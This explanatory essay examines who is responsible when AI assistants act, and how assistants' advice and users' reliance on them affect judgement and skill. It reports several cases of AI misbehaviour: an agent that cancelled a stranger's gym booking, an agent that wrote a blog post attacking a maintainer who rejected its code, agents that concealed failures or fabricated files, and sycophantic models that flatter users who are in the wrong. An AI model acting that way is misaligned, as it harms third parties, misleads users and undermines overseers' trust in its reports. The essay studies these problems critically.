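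Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that such machines usually work towards goals set by people, under human supervision. On this view they are more like junior partners than independent agents, and responsibility stays with the humans in charge. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there is a responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, but also asking them to explain themselves or to do better next time, and a machine's unpredictability doesn't prevent that.

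Another reply is that people can be to blame for a harm without having predicted exactly what it would be. A dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing which visitor it will bite. This suggests that Matthias's argument is strongest the first time a kind of machine does something surprising and gets weaker each time it happens again, so it is weaker for assistants, which have already surprised people.

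Often, many people are each slightly responsible. In the gym case, the AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as alleged developers and Bird as the user who deployed the agent. The booking software never checked who was cancelling whose reservation, so its supplier arguably did more to cause the harm than any of them. If they all blame one another, the stranger gets no explanation.

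### "It wasn't me"

In the gym case the user at least came forward. In February 2026 an agent attacked a volunteer's reputation, and its user stayed anonymous.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to the code, and Shambaugh turned it down because, as PC Gamer explains, the task was reserved for human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Gizmodo found the post's argument fairly unconvincing, but Shambaugh worried about what people, or other AI agents, would make of it when they looked up his name.

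Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* reports that the person running the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him it had acted on its own with little oversight. The essay, by a bioethicist, warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying that the bot did it. It mainly argues against giving AI systems legal personhood, which would write that excuse into law. An agent can produce an apology, but it can't accept a punishment or repair the damage. The gym agent wrote "Sorry about that — I should have been more careful", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, but the apology did not put the stranger back on the list.

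The operator's excuse of "little oversight" is weak even if it is true. Letting an agent publish whatever it produces about real people, and then not watching it, is itself a fault. And because the operator is anonymous, it is hard to rule out that they asked for the attack.

The bioethicist proposes a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises an agent's limits and remains answerable even if the agent exceeds them. Public naming seems excessive for someone whose assistant only books haircuts. For most personal assistants, a weaker rule would be enough: anyone the assistant harms can find out whose it is.

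The same episode shows how much easier things are when someone accepts responsibility. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and printed quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented them, and Ars Technica issued a statement admitting that AI had fabricated them. A publication is expected to answer for its quotations, so Ars Technica couldn't plausibly leave the blame with the software.

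### Do people blame someone less when a machine did it?

Responsibility laundering works only if other people accept the excuse, and researchers disagree about whether they will. Some expect machines to make good scapegoats. Others, following the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, expect humans to become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for failures they couldn't control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

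In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's bonus. Depending on the group, the agent was another person or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could also reward or punish the person who had made this choice for them, by adding up to €4 to that person's pay or taking up to €4 away. They set these amounts for every possible case before learning what had happened. The table shows the averages.

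| Available agent | Result | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Correct | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Person | Wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | Correct | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Algorithm | Wrong | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people could shift blame for a bad result to a machine but not to another person.

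The evidence for this is weak. The study reports no direct test of whether delegating to a machine had a larger effect than delegating to a person, and finding a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that it did. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more when it succeeded, not much less than the 45 cents they gained when it failed, so perhaps participants just slightly approved of using the algorithm. And the failures were honest mistakes in a puzzle, so nobody had to decide whether to forgive an actual wrong.

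*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did involve selfish behaviour. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, from a person or from GPT-4, in favour of one option. Then 633 Americans judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three away from the person they were punishing.

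The judges spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.34 on those who had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. Bad advice was therefore a partial excuse, which saved the person punished about 13 pence. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no difference to the punishment, but the judges held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's.

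These people had made the selfish choice themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment how the judges would have treated someone whose assistant made it for them. Neither study closely resembles the gym case, where an agent wronged a stranger in a way its user hadn't requested. Together the studies give users little reason to expect much leniency, and we can't determine from them how much users deserve.

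### Does supervising an assistant keep its user responsible?

The obvious answer is to have the user check what the assistant does. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency responded to the gym case by recommending that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users (ASD, 2026). If Bird had seen "cancel another member's reservation" and pressed "approve", there would be little doubt that he was responsible.

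But a user's approval counts for less if they can't properly check what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents work quickly and produce longer records of plans and actions than most people can follow. They also ask for permission repeatedly, and after enough harmless requests, users stop paying attention to what they approve (*approval fatigue*). People who no longer do a task themselves may also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it.

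This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The better a system works, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well, a tired user who approves everything helps train agents to make plans that are easy to approve. This training would favor a confident summary that leaves out an awkward detail over an honest one that makes the user stop and think.

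Their position paper contains no new experiment and relies heavily on research about other kinds of automation, self-reports, and studies of coders. Nobody seems to have followed users of personal assistants for a year to see whether their checking gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This difference is real but matters more for a long coding job than for one restaurant booking. The case for approval fatigue is stronger, since anyone who has clicked through cookie notices has some experience of it.

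Approval fatigue, even if common, only partly excuses users who approve something terrible without reading it. We blame drivers who fall asleep at the wheel for driving on when they knew they were tired, even though they had no control at the moment of the crash. Similarly, users who notice that they have stopped reading requests can be responsible for carrying on as before. Users have a better excuse if their assistant asks for approval forty times a day and gives them no sensible way to reduce the number of requests.

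Even an attentive user can check only what the assistant shows them. The gym agent told Bird, without being asked, that it had removed someone. Without that message, he would have seen only that he had moved up a place. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. One remedy they list is comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of what it did.

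Few people will read such a record after every errand, and many couldn't make sense of it. The company that built the assistant is in a much better position to check. So when an assistant leaves out something its user needed to know, the company should bear more of the responsibility.

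## What happens when people bring their quarrels and life choices to an assistant?

An assistant can leave out something its user needs to know even when it only gives advice. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend usually tells only their own side. If the assistant agrees with everything they say, they may never consider the friend's side and may not apologise when they should.

According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations with its chatbot Claude in March and April 2026. About a quarter of these conversations were about health, another quarter about work, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

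The main worry about such advice is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. Researchers used to measure it mainly by checking whether a model would accept false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a subtler form, in which the model approves of the user's actions, opinions or character. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

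### How often do models side with the user?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In October 2025 they reported that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In an extended version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the figure as 49%.

That figure combines three sets of questions. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. People approved of the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models approved of the poster's actions 51% of the time. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former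 supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47%. The figure is roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points, although "50% more" sounds like a ratio.

The approval is often hard to spot. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

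Most answers took no clear side, and these percentages leave them out. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful acts. So it explicitly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten, rather than one in two. That is less alarming, but an assistant that helps someone word a dishonest email without comment has hardly objected to it. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they count implicit approval.

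The comparison with people is also open to question. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that people also flatter each other and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how they talk in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They compared it with strangers because many users expect a neutral opinion. This reply is fair when someone asks "was I wrong?", because people can allow for a friend's loyalty but may not make the same allowance for a machine they believe to be impartial.

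Newer models probably flatter less. Anthropic used an AI grader to look for sycophancy, such as giving in when challenged or overpraising ideas. The grader found it in 9% of the guidance conversations from spring 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users disputed Claude's answers more often in relationship conversations, and across all topics Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users disputed its answers.

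Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations containing this kind of pressure. It tested the model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, the new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

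### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether flattery changes what people think and plan to do. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts, without knowing that the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that likewise either approved or disapproved of their actions.

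Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how flattered participants' ratings differed from the others'.

| Study | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
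| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The 2025 version of the paper contained only the first and third studies, with 1,604 participants between them.

The live chat is closest to how people use an assistant, and it had the smallest effects. Perhaps people are harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read about. Willingness to repair changed modestly, by half a point on a seven-point scale, but this was after a single short conversation.

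Participants' letters to the other person give a better idea of how they might behave than their ratings do. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones. One possible reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Participants still rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering models more, and were 13% more willing to use them again. Many described these models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

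Knowing more about the adviser did little to reduce its influence. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a person had, but it influenced their judgement just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 2,610 participants a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning slightly reduced trust, but it had no clear effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make up.

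### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared people whom the AI had flattered with people whom it had criticised, with no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. This matters less for the imagined conflicts, where forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong and an apology was probably due. But in the live chats, nobody knew who was to blame. A model that criticises everyone may lead some blameless people to apologise, and someone whose partner bullies them might be better off with the flattering model.

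Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison group, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral AI by adding a second step that removed approving language from its answers. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

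This isn't a direct contradiction, since feeling in the right is different from blaming the other person. But it suggests that one flattering chat may do less harm than the table implies, and that part of the difference comes from the effect, and perhaps the benefit, of being challenged.

Many people, but far from all, prefer an AI that flatters them to one that might challenge them. In another of these experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

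None of these experiments measured whether anyone later apologised to a real person. People who say they won't apologise may change their minds when they next see their friend. But a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, cited by Anthropic, found that people are very likely to follow guidance from AI even when the stakes are high.

### Disempowerment potential

Experiments can show that flattery has an effect, but not how often conversations go badly in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among 1.5 million that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

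They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The man who quarrelled with his sister over their mother's care could suffer all three. Suppose he asks a chatbot why she has stopped answering. If it tells him confidently that she is punishing him, and he believes it when she is just exhausted, that is *reality distortion*. If it tells him he owes her nothing, and he adopts this view although he has always thought families should forgive each other, that is *value judgement distortion*. If it writes a cold message and he sends it although he wanted to make peace, that is *action distortion*.

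Under this definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it or act on their values.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*. This is the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that are not truly their own. They compare it to seeing a doctor. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that control.

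They counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

They also looked for four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely:

- *Authority projection*: the user treats the AI as a superior, for example by telling it "you know better than me".
- *Attachment*: the user treats it as a close friend or romantic partner.
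- *Reliance and dependency*: the user struggles to get through the day without it.
- *Vulnerability*: the user is in a crisis, isolated or going through a major upheaval.

Disempowerment potential was more common where these factors were stronger. This doesn't establish that the factors caused it, since people may rely on an AI more because their judgement is already under strain.

### How common is it?

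An AI grader rated each type of distortion as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe types, but appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. To show what this could mean at a larger scale, Sharma and colleagues imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

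That would be almost 28 million conversations a year, though a few users may account for many of them. The calculation also assumes that users of other chatbots have the same kinds of conversations as Claude's users, which is doubtful.

Claude's average is low partly because about 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any type. The rate was about 5% for health and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and the latter is more relevant than the average to someone asking about a quarrel.

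However, a conversation could count as moderate without being very alarming. It was enough for the user to regularly hand a few significant decisions to the AI or repeatedly ask it to judge right and wrong. Some of the 8% may be people who asked for advice several times and got good advice.

The figure for severe cases has a different problem, which is that these cases are so rare that a small error rate can account for much of the total. If the grader wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated severe as agreement. There were also errors in the other direction, because an initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.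 Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these minimum figures, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice was bad. They found no actual value judgement distortion in this sample, but it would be very hard to detect, because a person who has absorbed someone else's values would normally describe them as their own.

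Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the numbers or follow the same users over time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on Claude usage data, so this may improve.

### Verdicts and scripts

The patterns Sharma and colleagues describe are more informative than the rates. In cases of reality distortion, the AI confirmed what the user already suspected far more often than it made things up, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. These conversations tended to escalate, as each confirmation gave the user something new to build on.

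In cases of value judgement distortion, users asked the AI questions such as "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?" After hearing only one side, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users rarely objected. One person's account of an argument can't support a diagnosis of the other person's character, though some of these judgements may have been correct, and people who are being mistreated do need to hear it.

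The most common kind of action distortion was scripting. In some conversations Claude wrote one romantic message after another, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Users often answered "perfect", sent the message and came back for the next one. Some scripts included manipulative tactics. The recipients presumably believed, like the sister in the earlier example, that the sender had thought about what to say.

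About 50 of the conversations involved users who had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached and who often regretted it. They had written to partners, former partners and relatives, and many of the messages had led to arguments, rejection or being blocked. Their reactions included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (An AI wrote these summaries to protect users' privacy, so the quotations may not be anyone's exact words.)

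"It wasn't me" is a weak excuse to give the person who received the message, since the user chose to send it, but it may accurately describe how the message felt. Still, regret is an imperfect sign of disempowerment. People are quicker to disown a message that ended a relationship than one that saved it, even if they put the same amount of thought into both. Some of these users may have sent exactly what they meant and later wished they had meant something else. Someone whose borrowed apology works, like the brother's, may never notice that anything is missing.

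### What users' ratings can show

Claude's users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three types of distortion.

Among interactions with signs of actual harm, those in which users had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs up than average, which is unsurprising since the evidence was often their regret. But those in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, and people who don't know that an answer misled them can't mark it down for that.

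The share of interactions with disempowerment potential also rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't find out why. Models may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Ratings also matter because companies use human preferences in training. A *preference model* learns to predict which answers people will like, and developers train the assistant to give answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples.

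If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as it got more to choose from. In fact their share hardly changed in either direction. So this preference model didn't share the apparent taste of the users who left ratings, but it also did little to protect them. (Whether companies have commercial reasons to please users in this way is a separate question.)

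### People who feel more capable

Sharma and colleagues could read what people typed but couldn't ask them about it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, asked people about their chatbot use instead of reading their chats. In spring 2025 they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Most kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices.

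These people most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. For example, one man fixed a door after sending a chatbot a photograph of a part he couldn't name. A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether their son's clinicians were any good, and no longer felt out of control.

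Mistakes did little to discourage them. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered much more than the missing presentation.

People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest benefits from the chatbot, while those with steady jobs and plenty of friends often treated it as just a useful tool. People who doubted themselves sometimes ended up worse off. One woman kept asking for new versions of work emails, then criticised herself for wasting time and concluded that ChatGPT's writing would always be better than hers. Many participants also worried about becoming dependent, but not enough to change their habits.

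Readers have good reasons to discount these reports a little. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, and people who found that chatbots made their lives worse would probably have stopped using them. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The participants mainly used chatbots rather than assistants that could act for them. But the interviews show how a conversation fits into the rest of a person's life, which transcripts can't show.

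### Feeling capable and being capable

Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory. Someone can feel more in control of their life without getting better at running it. One participant in Singapore said her chatbot had improved how she spoke at work, and she thought this had earned her more respect and better pay. She may be right, but she might have been promoted anyway.

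In the experiments on quarrels, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so a user's sense that a reply helped is poor evidence that it did. Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' well-being.

Still, feeling capable can help a person become capable. One musician told the interviewers that her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities and made her dreams seem worth pursuing. If this encouragement gets her to practise and book performances, it has increased her real agency, even if it slightly overstated her talent, but it has reduced her agency if it persuades her to quit her job because of a false picture of her prospects. An interviewer who met her in the first month might hear the same enthusiasm in both cases.

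The case of Angela, another participant, shows how hard it can be to tell empowerment from disempowerment. She had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and was estranged from her friends and family. She asked her chatbot about men, grief, diet and trouble at work, and called it her "advisor" and "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

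Beacock and colleagues describe this as an intense gain in agency. Sharma and colleagues' grader might well have flagged the same conversations, because she was vulnerable, felt attached to the AI and relied on it for major decisions. Both descriptions could be correct. Whether she was better off depends on facts that neither method can establish, such as what her partner was like and what she would have done without the advice.

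Angela may also have been wise to defer. She said that strong emotions clouded her judgement and that the AI helped her think clearly. A person who knows that grief or anger distorts their judgement has good reason to give weight to someone else's. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring isn't a problem in itself. Many people also have no better adviser available. Anthropic reports that some users told Claude they came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

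But deferring makes sense only if the adviser has something to add. A good doctor knows things the patient doesn't. A sycophantic chatbot mostly gives users their own opinion back in more confident language, so someone who defers to it about a quarrel is mostly relying on their own judgement when they have reason to distrust it.

A personal assistant could do better than this because it doesn't have to rely on the user's version of events. If it can read a man's messages with his sister, it can point out that she apologised on Tuesday and he didn't reply. But it could also use them to build a stronger case for his side. Nobody seems to have tested which is more likely, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can make models more sycophantic.

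An assistant can also send the message for the user. The people who regretted their scripted messages to partners and relatives at least had to copy the text and press send, which gave them one more chance to notice that they didn't mean the words.

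## Does relying on an assistant weaken skill and moral judgement?

People who regret a message an AI wrote for them have at least noticed that something was wrong with it. After years of approving such messages, they might stop noticing. This would be *moral deskilling*, which means losing, through lack of practice, the ability to notice, judge and respond well to moral situations.

Imagine a manager who hates giving criticism. A few times a month she has to tell someone that their work isn't good enough, that colleagues find them rude, or that they won't get the promotion they expected. Her assistant can read the project files and her correspondence, so she lets it write all this feedback and approves it after a quick look. The messages are clear and kind, and her staff prefer them to her old ones. Is she losing anything that matters?

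### Vallor's argument

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) took the idea of deskilling from debates about industrial work. Automation made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable, and she argued that newer technologies, such as automated weapons, new media and social robots, could do something similar to moral skills.

The argument rests on Aristotle's idea of *habituation*: people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. A child who shares toys because a parent insists may not see the point at first. With repeated practice and correction, the child starts to see when to share, and eventually wants to. Bad practice also forms habits, and Aristotle says that people who build badly become bad builders.

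Years of good practice lead to *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Rules can't replace it, because a rule such as "be honest about poor work" doesn't settle how honest to be, when, or in what words. Aristotle thought a young person could be excellent at geometry but not practically wise, since that takes experience of many particular cases.

Applied to assistants, the argument has four steps:

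1. People need practice in moral situations to develop practical wisdom, and probably to keep it.
2. Assistants take over some of those situations.
3. Users don't get equally good practice elsewhere.
4. So their practical wisdom may never form, or may fade.

The third step is the least secure. Vallor's title includes "upskilling" because she thinks technology could also improve moral skills. For example, the manager could use the time she saves to talk to her staff. Vallor is worried mainly because market and cultural forces don't currently favour the better outcome.

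The first step combines a claim about learning with a claim about forgetting. Aristotle clearly supports Vallor on learning. He seems to contradict her on forgetting, because he wrote that virtuous activities last even longer than scientific knowledge. But he thought they last because good people spend their lives doing them continuously, and an assistant could interrupt that practice.

In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, Vallor compares AI models to mirrors because they learn patterns from records of what people have said and done, and reflect those patterns back. People need practical wisdom most when the old patterns don't fit. Most of the manager's cases are probably ordinary enough for a good model to handle, but she may have learned to handle the unusual ones by working through the ordinary ones.

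### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that relying on an assistant weakens skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 that doctors carried out without its help in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

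The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so this would be a remarkably fast decline. There are other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the clinics' workload had risen from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

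Rushed examinations or a change in patients would also explain two other results at least as well as lost skill would. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as they had before the AI system arrived. And even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before, though this difference could be due to chance.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less able. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but it would still be a serious problem in moral life, because paying attention is a large part of moral skill.

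*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concluded that field evidence of deskilling consisted of this one contested study, older lessons from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

Some studies of experienced workers found no loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month randomised trial by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. According to The Signal, a newsletter, 133 lawyers took part, and those who had been using AI did about a third of a standard deviation better than the others on a final task without it. The gain came from senior lawyers. Junior lawyers showed no change on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had let it do their work. Yao also cites a study of call-centre staff who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled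 chats faster than they had before they started using it.

So there is little good evidence that experienced people quickly lose what they know. But three months is a short time, and the manager might use her assistant for twenty years.

### What learners miss

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which published the research. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance.

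Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after 10 to 15 minutes of fraction problems. In their first experiment, people who had used an AI assistant solved 57% of the final problems after losing access to it, compared with 74% for people who never had one. However, the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems, but this difference was no longer statistically clear in the second experiment.

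In both studies, the results depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Test without AI | Had let the AI do the work | Had asked for explanations or hints | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding quiz (Shen and Tamkin) | 39% | 65% | 67% |
| Fractions (Liu and colleagues) | 65% | 76% | 77% |

The coding figures for AI users come from only four people who delegated everything and seven who asked only about concepts. People in both studies also chose how to use the AI, so the more diligent may have chosen to ask for hints. The fractions experiment shows some sign of this, because participants who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although neither group had help.

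An experiment with Turkish high-school students avoids this problem because the researchers decided what kind of help each student got. Yao reports that an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

The most famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), offers weaker evidence. In it, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. Over four months, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. Eighteen people returned for a final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write unaided and still showed reduced connectivity.

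Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that such a study needed about 159 participants. They also noted that lower connectivity might only reflect a different strategy or less motivation, and that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had no help. People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write, so failing to do so doesn't mean that their memory has got worse. But the manager may not remember what her second paragraph said if an employee asks what she meant by it.

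The longest and most worrying study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20% compared with those of students who never used it. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by about as much, but the full loss took around two years to appear, so short trials could miss it.

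This wasn't a randomised trial, so the AI users might have done worse anyway. A teenager who has lost interest in school, for example, might start using AI for that reason. Strömberg and colleagues assume that without AI the two groups' scores would have changed in the same way. Even so, the details fit the idea that the loss came from missed practice. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably handing it over to the AI. Those who spent as long on it as other students lost little.

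### Does any of this apply to moral skill?

None of these studies measured moral skill. The closest may be an experiment that Shen and Tamkin cite, in which AI helped people with tasks such as writing a performance review. Their work improved, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. The help taught them nothing lasting, but this isn't evidence that their skills got worse.

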